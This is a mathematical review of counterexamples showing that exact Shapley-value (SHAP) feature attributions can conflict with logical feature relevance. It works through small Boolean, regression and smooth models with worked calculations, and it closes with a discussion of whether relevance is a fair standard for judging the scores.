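Yu and colleagues had to turn SHAP's scores into lists of features before they could test them with a solver, and Shapley values do not guarantee that such a list forces the prediction. The guarantee concerns the scores themselves and predates SHAP. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used Shapley values to explain predictions seven years before SHAP appeared, and SHAP built on their value function. They wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets "a contribution of 0", and that if one feature value has a larger contribution than another, "it has a larger influence on the model's prediction". They also concluded that the contributions capture every way in which a feature affects the classifier's output.

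They intended people to read the scores for one prediction at a time. In one of their examples, a random forest predicts that a patient's breast cancer will not recur, and the scores attribute this prediction mostly to a low number of positive lymph nodes. They report that oncologists found this type of explanation very useful.

To test these claims, we need an exact definition of "influence". Huang and Marques-Silva use relevance, under which a feature influences a prediction if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient set for the instance. Others dispute this definition, but if we accept it, a few very small classifiers are enough to refute the claims.

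### Ruling out sampling error

The refutation began when Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, tested how closely the SHAP tool approximates exact SHAP scores. They trained decision trees on six datasets with yes/no features and converted the trees into a kind of logical circuit for which exact scores can be computed quickly. They gave the tool uniformly sampled inputs so that both calculations were based on the same assumption about the data. The tool ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 113 of 3,200 instances (3.5%).

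This result alone would not refute the theory, because a tool can estimate a sound quantity poorly. But even the exact scores were non-zero for some irrelevant features and zero for some relevant ones.

More computation can't correct an error in the exact score. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that about 65,000 samples per feature are enough, even in the worst case, to bring 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the exact value. If the exact score of an irrelevant feature is 1/12, extra samples bring the estimate closer to 1/12, not to zero.

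With three or four yes/no features, we can compute exact Shapley values by hand from the truth table. The calculations below weight every input equally, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's definition does, so the counterexamples don't depend on an unusual choice of distribution.

### An irrelevant feature that scores 1/12

The first classifier has three yes/no features:

κ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃)

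The instance v = (0, 0, 1) has class 0. Both brackets require x₁ = 1, so x₁ = 0 forces class 0 and {1} is a sufficient set. Fixing only features 2 and 3 is not enough, because (1, 0, 1) has class 1. Every sufficient set therefore contains feature 1, so {1} is the only minimal one. Feature 1 is relevant, and features 2 and 3 are irrelevant.

The exact scores depend on eight averages, one for each set of features we can fix at the instance's values:

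| Features fixed | Inputs left | Average of κ | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3/8 | No |
| {1} | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| {2} | 4 | 1/4 | No |
| {3} | 4 | 1/2 | No |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 1/2 | No |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The score of feature 3 is a weighted sum of the changes that occur when we add feature 3 to each set that lacks it. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for a set of one feature and 1/3 for a set of two. Taking the sets in the order ∅, {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, we get:

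Sv(3) = 1/3 × (1/2 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 0) = 1/24 + 0 + 1/24 + 0 = 1/12

The same calculation gives −10/24 for feature 1 and −1/24 for feature 2. The three scores add up to −3/8, which is the output at v minus the overall average.

The 1/12 comes entirely from inputs with x₁ = 1. Among those, x₃ = 1 guarantees class 1, whereas with x₃ = 0 the class depends on x₂. Fixing x₃ at 1 therefore raises the average when x₁ is not fixed. Once we fix x₁ at its actual value of 0, x₃ does not affect the class.

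The ranking is still right in this example, since feature 1's score is five times as large as feature 3's, so a reader who looks only at the top feature would not be misled. But the example refutes the claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero.

### A relevant feature that scores zero

In the second classifier, feature 3 acts as a switch:

κ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃)

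The class equals x₁ when x₃ is 0 and x₂ when x₃ is 1. The instance is (1, 1, 1), with class 1. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Fixing features 1 and 2 is enough because the class is then 1 for either value of x₃. Fixing features 2 and 3 is enough because the class then equals x₂, which is 1. All three features are relevant because each belongs to at least one of these sets.

The score of feature 3 again has four parts:

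| Already fixed | Average before | Average after fixing feature 3 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| {1} | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| {2} | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

If we know only that x₁ = 1, fixing the switch at 1 lowers the average output, because x₁ no longer affects the class. If we know only that x₂ = 1, fixing the switch at 1 raises the average, because x₂ then determines the class. These changes are equal in size, opposite in sign and equally weighted, so the switch's Shapley value is exactly zero. Features 1 and 2 have Shapley values of 1/8 and 3/8, respectively.

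This counterexample holds even if "influence" doesn't mean relevance. Feature 3 also fails the strong test for "does not matter", because changing it alone changes the class from 1 at (1, 0, 0) to 0 at (1, 0, 1). So a score of zero shows neither that the classifier ignores the feature nor that the feature is irrelevant to this prediction.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* uses the same function, with features 1 and 3 swapped, to produce both failures. In the numbering used here, the other instance is (1, 0, 1), with class 0. The only minimal sufficient set for this instance is {2, 3}, so feature 1 is irrelevant, yet its score is 1/8. Feature 1 has the same score at (1, 1, 1), where it is relevant, so no threshold or rescaling of its score could distinguish the two cases.

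### The five failure types

In their later paper, Huang and Marques-Silva define five ways scores can conflict with relevance. Here, "larger" means larger in absolute value.

| Type | What happens at a single instance |
|---|---|
| I1 | An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score |
| I2 | An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one |
| I3 | A relevant feature has a score of zero |
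| I4 | An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant feature has a score of zero |
| I5 | An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all |

The types overlap. I4 means that I1 and I3 occur together, and it implies I2 because any non-zero score is larger than zero. I5 also implies I2, since a classifier with more than one class has at least one relevant feature for every instance. I2 implies I1. I1 is the mildest failure and by far the most common, while I2 and I5 directly contradict using the scores to rank features.

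Huang and Marques-Silva give four example functions. They need no separate one for I2, because the I5 function covers it.

| Type | Classifier | Instance and class | Irrelevant features | Scores, in feature order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) | (0, 0, 1), class 0 | 2, 3 | −0.417, −0.042, 0.083 |
| I3 | (x₁ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) | (1, 1, 1), class 1 | none | 0.125, 0.375, 0 |
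| I4 | (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₄) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) | (0, 0, 1, 1), class 0 | 3 | −0.125, −0.333, 0.083, 0 |
| I5 | x₄ ∧ (exactly one of x₁, x₂, x₃ is 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1), class 0 | 4 | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 |

The I4 function is the four-feature example from the first section, where irrelevant feature 3 scored 1/12. Feature 4 is relevant but scores zero because it is again a switch, and its positive and negative contributions cancel.

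In the I5 function, the class is always 0 when x₄ = 0 and depends on the other three features when x₄ = 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the values of those three features force class 0 regardless of x₄. The only minimal sufficient set is {1, 2, 3}, so feature 4 is irrelevant.

To compute feature 4's score, we compare the averages with the gate free and with the gate open:

- With nothing else fixed, opening the gate raises the average from 3/16 to 3/8. The weight is 1/4, so this contributes 3/64.
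- With one of the other features fixed, the average rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The weight is 1/12, and there are three such sets, so together they contribute 1/16.
- With two of the others fixed, the average again rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the three sets contribute another 1/16.
- With all three fixed, the average is 0 either way.

The total is 11/64, or about 0.17. Each relevant feature gets −23/192, or about −0.12. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) represent the same function as a decision tree, with the features renumbered and their 0s and 1s swapped. Their step-by-step calculation gives the same scores.

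Marques-Silva and Huang found functions in which an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant feature with the same sign, so the ranking can mislead even when only scores of the same sign are compared. In the gate example, the irrelevant feature's score is positive and the other three are negative. One could defend these scores by arguing that the positive sign just means that an open gate favours class 1, and that the gate should not be ranked against features that favour class 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the gate plays no role in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it.

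### The honours student

*Explainability is Not a Game*, a revised version of their paper in *Communications of the ACM*, has a more striking example. A decision tree predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student at a small college will take up. Feature 1 is whether the student is an honours student, feature 2 is whether the student comes from an urban household, and feature 3 is the field of study (0 for humanities, 1 for arts, 2 for sciences).

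The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban households, seven for arts students from urban households, and none for the rest. The instance is (1, 1, 2), an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Her honours status alone determines the prediction, so feature 1 is the only relevant feature.

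Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still use this tree as a leading example of the problem. The averages are:

| Features fixed | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 17/12 |
| {2} | 5/3 |
| {3} | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | 1/2 |
| any set containing 1 | 1 |

One cell of the published calculation gives 10/12 for {2}. This is a misprint for 5/3, because the predictions add up to 10 over six inputs, not twelve. The final scores are correct.

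For honours status, the calculation is:

Sv(1) = 1/3 × (1 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1 − 5/3) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = −5/36 − 4/36 + 3/36 + 6/36 = 0

Fixing honours status lowers the average when the field of study is free, because it rules out the arts students' fours and sevens. It raises the average when the field is fixed at sciences, because non-honours science students get zero. The two effects cancel exactly, so honours status scores zero. Field of study scores −1/2 and the urban household scores 1/12, although both are irrelevant.

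The only relevant feature therefore has a Shapley value of zero, and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *Explainability is Not a Game* reports that this pattern does not occur in any Boolean classifier with four Boolean features.

The article then changes two of the tree's twelve predictions. For non-honours arts students, one prediction drops from four activities to two and the other from seven to three. The predictions for honours students stay the same, and the explanation in terms of sufficient sets is still {1}. But the scores become 10/36 for honours status, 1/36 for household and −8/36 for field of study. The change moves honours status from last place to first, although it affects only students who are in neither honours nor the sciences.

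The original tree is a weaker counterexample to Štrumbelj and Kononenko than the yes/no functions are. Their definition uses the classifier's output for one chosen class, usually the predicted one, instead of averaging class numbers. For an ordinary classifier, that output is 1 if it predicts the class and 0 otherwise. For the class "one activity", the output is 1 exactly when the student is in honours. Feature 1 then scores 1/2 and the other two score zero, so the failure disappears.

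Averaging the predictions makes sense if they are real quantities, such as a number of activities, but the tree is then closer to a regression model, and regression models have their own counterexamples. If the classes are only labels, the scores depend on which numbers someone assigned to them. *Explainability is Not a Game* itself names the use of class values as one of two causes of misleading scores. This cause does not apply to two classes coded 0 and 1, because coding the other class as 1 only reverses the signs of the scores. The four yes/no functions therefore do refute the original claim, provided that "influence" means relevance.

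### What the average adds

The other cause the article names is that the formula counts every set of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had good reason to count them all. Earlier methods ignored one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. For the expression "1 OR 1", ignoring either value leaves the result at 1, so those methods gave both values a score of zero. Averaging over all subsets gives each value a score of 1/8.

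Relevance also gives the right answer in this case, because either 1 alone is a minimal sufficient set. Relevance and Shapley values both take all sets of features into account, but they use different information about each set. A sufficiency check tests only whether every remaining input keeps the class, whereas the Shapley formula uses the average, which depends on how many of the remaining inputs have each class.

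We can see the effect by sorting the steps in a Shapley calculation for a yes/no classifier. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that adding a feature to a set that is already sufficient leaves the average unchanged. All non-zero contributions therefore come from adding a feature to an insufficient set. If the new feature makes the set sufficient, the average moves all the way to the predicted class; otherwise, it can move in either direction.

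A feature is relevant exactly when adding it to at least one insufficient set makes that set sufficient. An irrelevant feature never does this, so its entire score comes from adding it to insufficient sets that stay insufficient. Such additions produce the 1/12 in the first example and the 11/64 in the gate example.

Steps that complete a sufficient set always move a relevant feature's score towards the predicted class, but changes between insufficient sets can cancel them. For the switch, fixing feature 3 contributes, before weighting, +1/4 after feature 2, where it completes a sufficient set, and −1/4 after feature 1, where the set remains insufficient.

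The inputs behind these changes can be quite unlike the instance or close to it. The fours and sevens that determine the honours student's scores belong to people who differ from her in at least two of three features. In the gate example, each of the three inputs with class 1 differs from the instance in only one feature. All of these inputs differ from the instance in a feature whose value in the instance helps force the prediction.

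### Why no axiom is broken

None of these scores violates a Shapley axiom. The relevant one is the dummy, or null-player, axiom, which gives a player zero if adding it to any group never changes the group's worth. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that, under a closely related definition of the game, a feature scores zero if the model's output never depends on it. Swapping such a feature's value never changes the output, so every term in its score is zero.

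An irrelevant feature need not be a null player. In the first example, fixing feature 3 raises the average from 3/8 to 1/2, so the null-player axiom doesn't apply to it. Feature 3 has no effect on the classifier's output when x₁ = 0, but it can affect the output when x₁ = 1. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) draw a similar distinction for functions in general, between a feature that has no effect anywhere and one whose lack of effect is limited to a neighbourhood of a particular input.

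Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sentence about features with "no influence on the prediction" is therefore true if it refers to null players and false if it refers to irrelevant features. The phrase "the prediction" suggests irrelevant features, since they were explaining one prediction for one input, but their axiom supports the claim only for null players.

The converse fails even for null players, as the switch shows. *InstaSHAP* (2025) illustrates this with the function cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), for which the score of x₁ is cos(2πx₁). This is zero at x₁ = 1/4, even though the function depends on x₁. The paper recommends checking whether a feature's score varies across inputs. This works for the switch, where feature 3 scores zero at (1, 1, 1) but −1/4 at (1, 0, 1). The check can show that the classifier uses a feature somewhere, but not whether the feature matters for the prediction being explained.

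The axioms themselves help to cause the failure. In the switch function, the two brackets can never be true together, so κ is the sum of two simpler functions, x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ and x₂ ∧ x₃. The additivity axiom requires feature 1's score to be the sum of its scores for these two functions. Feature 1 has no effect on the second function, so the null-player axiom gives it a score of zero there. Its whole score therefore comes from the first function, which doesn't involve x₂. As a result, feature 1 must have the same score at (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), although it is relevant at only one of these points.

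This argument does not use the Shapley weights, so any scoring rule that satisfies the additivity and dummy axioms will give feature 1 equal scores at the two instances, as long as the worth of a set is the expected output. Making zero scores match irrelevance requires giving up an axiom or changing the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the misleading scores solely to the value function, which they change while keeping Shapley values.

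## Counterexamples of any size, and for smooth models

The yes/no functions in the previous section have three or four features and were found by a deliberate search. A reader could accept the arithmetic and still doubt that it matters for models with dozens of features, or for models that output a quantity instead of a class.

### Searching every function of four features

There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions of four yes/no features, because each function assigns a zero or a one to each of 16 points. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva analyzed every function with each point as the instance, 1,048,576 cases in all, and computed the exact scores and the relevant features from the truth table.

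| Failure | Functions with at least one failing instance | Share of functions | Times found |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1: irrelevant feature, non-zero score | 65,320 | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| I2: irrelevant feature above a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| I3: relevant feature, zero score | 7,800 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| I4: I1 and I3 together | 2,592 | 3.96% | 5,728 |

The examples in the previous section are therefore not rare. But a function counts in this table if it fails at even one of its 16 points, so the percentages overstate how often a user would encounter these failures. I2, the failure that corrupts rankings, occurs in 62% of the functions but only about 10% of the instances. I4 occurs in at most about 0.5% of instances.

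The search also turned up more than 1,500 instances, roughly one in 700, where every irrelevant feature has a larger score than every relevant one. The example that Huang and Marques-Silva print is the gate function from the previous section in disguise, with the features renamed and the classes swapped. (Their truth table has 17 digits instead of 16, but dropping a final 1 gives the gate function and the scores they report.)

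Exhaustive search can't go much further, because there are about 4.3 billion functions of five features and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of six. Huang and Marques-Silva report similar observations for larger functions, but they could check only a fraction of them.

### A feature that can only help

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva constructed counterexamples instead of searching for them. In each proof, they join smaller functions using one or two new features.

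For I1, they start with two functions of the same features, κ₁ and κ₂, where κ₂ is weaker. That is, κ₂ gives 1 wherever κ₁ does, and in at least one other place. A new feature n chooses between them:

κ(x, xₙ) = κ₁(x) if xₙ = 0, and κ₂(x) if xₙ = 1

The instance has xₙ = 1 and a point where κ₂ gives 0, so κ₁ gives 0 there too.

Feature n is irrelevant because no minimal sufficient set can contain it. If a sufficient set contains n, then κ₂ gives 0 at every point that agrees with the instance on the rest of the set. κ₁ also gives 0 at all those points, so the rest of the set is sufficient without n.

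Its score is still positive. Fixing n after a set S changes the average output by

½ × (average of κ₂ − average of κ₁)

where both averages run over the points that agree with the instance on S. This is never negative, and it is positive when S is empty, so nothing can cancel it. With κ₁ = x₁ ∧ x₂ and κ₂ = x₁, the result is the three-feature classifier whose irrelevant third feature scores 1/12.

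Under the condition on κ₁ and κ₂, switching feature n from 0 to 1 can move the class from 0 to 1 but never back. Every yes/no feature that affects the class in a logistic regression or naive Bayes model behaves like this, in one direction or the other. Suppose having a guarantor can only help a loan applicant, and the model rejects someone who has one. The guarantor is irrelevant to the rejection but gets a positive score. I1 is the most common failure, but in this form it is also the easiest to excuse, because the guarantor did count in the applicant's favour and many people would therefore call the score correct.

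*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a second proof that removes that excuse. It reverses the arrangement, so that xₙ = 1 selects the stricter function. Fixing feature n now moves the average towards the predicted class 0, so the score looks like support for the prediction. Such a feature could easily be relevant, so the proof also requires the two functions to have the same minimal changing sets at the instance, which keeps the feature irrelevant. In the same three-feature classifier, feature 2 is an example, with a score of −1/24.

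### Two copies and a switch

Huang and Marques-Silva construct a classifier that gives a relevant feature a score of zero. They take any non-constant function of m features and copy it onto m new features. One more feature, the switch, determines which copy sets the class. The instance has class 1, the same values in both copies, and the switch set to the second copy.

Every set of features fixed before the switch has a mirror image, obtained by swapping the features of each copy with their counterparts in the other. If fixing the switch after a set raises the average output, fixing it after the mirror image lowers the average by the same amount. The two sets have the same size and therefore the same Shapley weight, so their contributions cancel and the switch's score is exactly zero.

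The switch is still relevant. Fixing it together with the second copy's features forces the prediction, but fixing those features alone does not, because the first copy, whose features are free, could then decide the class.

When each copy has one feature, this is the three-feature switch function from the previous section. The proof covers only odd numbers of features, but the result extends to even numbers because adding a feature that the classifier ignores doesn't change the other features' scores.

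For I4, another feature sits above the switch. When this feature is 0, the class is 1 only if both copies give 1. When it is 1, the switch selects which copy determines the class. Requiring both copies to give 1 is stricter than requiring only the selected copy to, so by the first construction the extra feature is irrelevant but has a non-zero score. The switch still has a score of zero. When each copy has one feature, the result is the four-feature example from the start of this report.

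Unlike the non-zero scores, the zero scores require the features to have the same distribution in both copies, which is always the case when all inputs have equal weight. If the distributions differed, the switch's score would usually be non-zero. The I1 argument only requires that the features be independent and that every combination of values have non-zero probability.

### Misranking that grows with size

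The construction for I5 uses Hamming distance, the number of features in which two points differ. Let κ₁ be a function of m features that is 1 at the points at distance 1 from the instance and 0 everywhere else, including at the instance itself. A new feature n acts as a gate. The class equals κ₁ when the gate is open, as it is at the instance, and is 0 when the gate is closed. The gate is irrelevant by the same argument as before, with the constant function 0 as the stricter function.

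Suppose k of the other features are still free when we fix the gate. With the gate open, k of the 2ᵏ remaining points have class 1, and opening the gate doubles the average, so the gain is k/2ᵏ⁺¹. In a random order, k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m. The gate's score is therefore:

Sv(n) = 1/(m + 1) × Σ k/2ᵏ⁺¹ = (2ᵐ⁺¹ − m − 2) / ((m + 1) × 2ᵐ⁺¹)

Huang and Marques-Silva then need a long series of inequalities to show that the other scores are smaller. There is a shorter route. The other m features play identical roles, so they have equal scores, and all the scores together must add up to the output at the instance minus the overall average, which is −m/2ᵐ⁺¹. Each relevant feature j therefore gets:

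Sv(j) = −1/2ᵐ⁺¹ − Sv(n)/m

| Features in total | Gate's score | Each relevant feature's score | Ratio of sizes | Inputs with class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.172 | −0.120 | 1.4 | 3 of 16 |
| 10 | 0.099 | −0.012 | 8.3 | 9 of 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.050 | −0.0026 | 19.0 | 19 of 1,048,576 |

As the number of features grows, the ranking gets worse, but the classifier also becomes less realistic. With 20 features, it outputs 0 everywhere except at 19 points clustered around the instance, and nobody would deliberately train such a classifier.

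The construction for I2 is more flexible because it adds a gate and a switch to a base function that can be chosen fairly freely. When the gate is open, the classifier also assigns class 1 to either the instance's own values for the base features or the neighbours of that point, depending on the switch. At the instance, the gate is open and the switch selects the neighbours, so the class is 0. Flipping the switch changes the class, so the switch is relevant. The gate is irrelevant because opening it can only add 1s, yet it gets a larger score than the switch. In a variant for seven or more features, both scores are positive, so the problem remains even if only scores of the same sign are compared.

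### How many functions the proofs cover

Huang and Marques-Silva count the choices of starting function in each construction, which gives a minimum number of failing functions for n features.

| Failure | Guaranteed number of functions | For n = 4 | Found by search for n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 2^(2^(n−1)) − n − 3 | 249 | 65,320 |
| I2 | 2^(2^(n−2) − (n−2) − 1) − 1 | 1 | 40,448 |
| I3, odd n | 2^(2^((n−1)/2)) − 2 | – | 7,800 |
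| I4, even n | 2^(2^((n−2)/2)) − 2 | 2 | 2,592 |

(The I1 formula seems to contain a small slip. The proof needs a κ₂ with at least two 1s and at least one 0, and there are 2^(2^(n−1)) − 2^(n−1) − 2 of those, or 246 for four features. Nothing depends on the difference.)

These numbers grow doubly exponentially. The guarantee for I1 rises from 249 functions of four features to more than four billion functions of six. But the total number of functions of n features, 2^(2^n), grows faster, and the I1 guarantee is only about its square root. For ten features, it covers one function in 2⁵¹². The I2 guarantee is weaker. For four features, it covers only one of the 65,536 functions, while the search found 40,448.

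The I1 formula counts only one κ₁ for each κ₂. Counting every valid pair raises the guaranteed number of counterexamples among the four-feature functions to 5,796, about 9% of those functions, but that share also shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the failures exist for functions of every size. They introduce their proofs as an answer to how frequently the failures occur in large functions, but the proofs don't establish a frequency. They say the constructions give "ample confidence" that the number of affected functions is significant, but leave the distribution of such functions to future research.

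### Six trained trees

The search gives some evidence of how often counterexamples occur, but it weights every truth table equally, and most truth tables look nothing like a trained model. Huang and Marques-Silva's evidence for trained models comes from six decision trees, which they checked on every possible input.

An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on 995 of the 3,200 inputs, with rates for individual trees ranging from 3.1% to 59.4%. The tree for the nine-feature dataset xd6 did particularly badly, with at least two of the three top-ranked features irrelevant on 25.8% of its inputs. On one of those inputs, two irrelevant features ranked above six of the seven relevant ones. None of the six trees produced an I3 or I4 failure.

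So misranking occurs in trained models, while exact zeros for relevant features may come mainly from construction and exhaustive search. The sample is narrow, since all six datasets were generated artificially from logical rules such as parity, and none has more than ten features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extended the counterexamples to features with more than two values and to classifiers with more than two classes. It is still unknown how often the failures occur in large models trained on real data, where exact scores usually take too much computation to obtain.

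### When the output is a quantity

The objection to averaging class labels weakened the honours-student example, but it does not apply to regression models, since they predict a number, such as a price.

The definition of a sufficient set does need adjusting, since almost any change to the input changes a real-valued output slightly. Létoffé and colleagues introduce a tolerance, δ, and treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than δ. With ρ for the model's output, a set S is sufficient if:

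for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then |ρ(x) − ρ(v)| ≤ δ

Minimal sufficient sets and relevance follow as before. The Shapley calculation doesn't involve δ at all.

One of their examples has two features, each between −1/2 and 3/2, and three rules:

- If x₁ ≥ 1/2, the output is x₁.
- If x₁ < 1/2 and x₂ < 1/2, the output is x₂ − 2.
- If x₁ < 1/2 and x₂ ≥ 1/2, the output is x₂ + 1.

The instance is (1, 1), with output 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 keeps the output at 1 for every value of x₂. Fixing only x₂ at 1 is not sufficient, because the output is 2 when x₁ = 0. So {1} is the only minimal sufficient set, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

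The first rule covers half of the square, where the output averages 1. The other two rules cover a quarter each, with averages of −2 and 2. The overall average is therefore 1/2. With x₂ fixed at 1, the output averages 1 on half of the remaining points and is 2 on the other half, so the average is 3/2.

| Features fixed | none | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |

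With only two features, every step has weight 1/2:

Sv(1) = ½ × (1 − 1/2) + ½ × (1 − 3/2) = 0

Sv(2) = ½ × (3/2 − 1/2) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/2

The feature that settles the output by itself scores zero, and the irrelevant feature gets the whole difference between the output and the average.

Létoffé and colleagues choose a δ below 1/4 and say that outputs count as the same only when x₁ is exactly 1. This isn't quite right, since x₁ = 1.1 gives an output of 1.1, which is within a tolerance of 0.2. Their conclusion still holds for any δ below 1. At δ = 1, fixing feature 2 also becomes sufficient, and both features are relevant. From δ = 3.5 upwards, every output counts as the same and neither feature is relevant. In regression, whether a feature counts as irrelevant therefore depends on the choice of δ, which needs a justification based on the application.

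### Continuous and differentiable models

The output of that model jumps at x₁ = 1/2, whereas many models in use are continuous. Some satisfy a stronger condition, Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output changes by at most a constant C times the distance between any two inputs. Researchers use such bounds to protect models against adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause a large change in the output. Even models that satisfy this condition can get misleading scores.

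Létoffé and colleagues answer with a family of Lipschitz-continuous models of two features, each between 0 and 2, again with the instance (1, 1). A parameter α, which can be any number except 0, sets the size of the error. For positive α, their four-part formula simplifies to

ρ(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + (x₁ − 1) × g

where g depends on the quarter of the square:

| | x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 0 | 28α(x₂ − 1) |
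| x₁ ≥ 1 | 4α | 4α(2 − x₂) |

The pieces join continuously because the two entries in each row agree at x₂ = 1, and the factor x₁ − 1 is zero at x₁ = 1, so g makes no difference there. Because of that factor, the output is also 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and feature 2 is irrelevant for any tolerance below 1 + 4α. The four averages, in the same order as before, are 1 − α, 1, 1 + α and 1. Feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores α.

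Setting α = 1/2 gives the same averages as the previous model. (The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues prints α = 1/4 beside those averages, which is a slip.)

Increasing α makes the irrelevant feature's score as large as we like, while the relevant feature's score stays at zero. It also makes the model steeper. Near x₂ = 2, the output can change 1 + 28α times as fast as x₁, which is 15 times as fast for α = 1/2. A fixed Lipschitz constant therefore limits how misleading the scores can be for this family, but doesn't rule out misleading scores.

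These models still have creases along x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, where they are not differentiable. Létoffé and colleagues argue that one can smooth the creases out. In a narrow strip around each crease, they replace the function with polynomials that match its value and first n derivatives at the edges of the strip and leave the averages unchanged. They give this argument only in outline. It produces a model that is differentiable n times, for any chosen n, but they claim the result for infinitely differentiable functions.

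The stronger claim is true, and a single polynomial on the same square is enough to prove it:

ρ(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 3α(x₁ − 1)²(1 − 6(x₂ − 1)²)

Fixing x₁ at 1 again forces the output to be 1. Fixing x₂ at 1 gives 1 + 3α(x₁ − 1)², which can differ from 1 by up to 3|α|, so feature 2 is irrelevant for any tolerance below 3|α|. Over the interval from 0 to 2, (x₁ − 1)² averages 1/3 and 1 − 6(x₂ − 1)² averages −1, while 1 − 6(x₂ − 1)² equals 1 at x₂ = 1. The four averages are again 1 − α, 1, 1 + α and 1, and the scores are 0 and α. A polynomial on a bounded square is also Lipschitz continuous, so this example covers both kinds of smoothness.

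## Whether logical relevance is a fair test of Shapley values

Anyone can recompute the scores in the last two sections from the classifiers' definitions, and the few slips in the published calculations don't affect the conclusions. The dispute is about the standard used to judge the scores. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading if they break the rule that a feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Someone who rejects that rule can accept every calculation and conclude only that Shapley values and logical relevance are different measures.

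Few critics have addressed this question in print. The web page of *Explainability is Not a Game* has no reader comments, and there seem to be no public conference reviews of the refutation paper. Most of the known objections come from a list that Huang and Marques-Silva published in October 2023. Some were comments on their earlier reports, but they don't name the commenters.

### The case for relevance

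An irrelevant feature is never needed, either to keep the prediction or to change it. Huang and Marques-Silva put this in terms of rules that predict the class from the instance's own values. If such a rule is correct and has no superfluous condition, it never mentions an irrelevant feature. For any correct rule that does mention one, there is a shorter correct rule that doesn't, and Occam's razor favours the shorter rule.

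*Explainability is Not a Game* adds that if explanations could include unneeded features, a list of all the features would explain every prediction. It also argues that irrelevant features can take any value without affecting the prediction, which makes them "absolutely unimportant". But they can vary freely only while the features in some sufficient set keep their values. Household and field of study make no difference for the honours student, but they fully determine the prediction for students outside the honours programme.

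### Adversarial examples

In the October 2023 report, Huang and Marques-Silva give a further argument, based on adversarial examples. Here, an adversarial example is any input that the classifier assigns to a different class from the instance. They prove that an adversarial example that changes as few features as possible never changes an irrelevant one.

One of their classifiers has three yes/no features and four classes. If x₁ = 1, the class is 1. Otherwise, the class is 3 if x₃ = 1, 2 if only x₂ = 1, and 0 if both are 0. The instance is (1, 0, 0), which has class 1. Changing x₁ alone changes the class to 0, and changing the other two features has no effect while x₁ = 1. The only minimal adversarial example therefore changes only x₁.

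| Features fixed | none | {1} | {2} | {3} | {2, 3} | any other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average class | 3/2 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

For feature 1, the calculation is:

Sv(1) = 1/3 × (1 − 3/2) + 1/6 × (1 − 5/4) + 1/6 × (1 − 1) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = −1/24

Feature 2 gets −4/24 and feature 3 gets −7/24. The one feature an attacker needs to change has the smallest score.

This example has the same weakness as the honours student example, because it also averages class numbers. The failure again disappears if we compute separate Shapley values for the probability of each class, an option that *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes. But the theorem about adversarial examples doesn't depend on class numbers, and it also covers the yes/no counterexamples.

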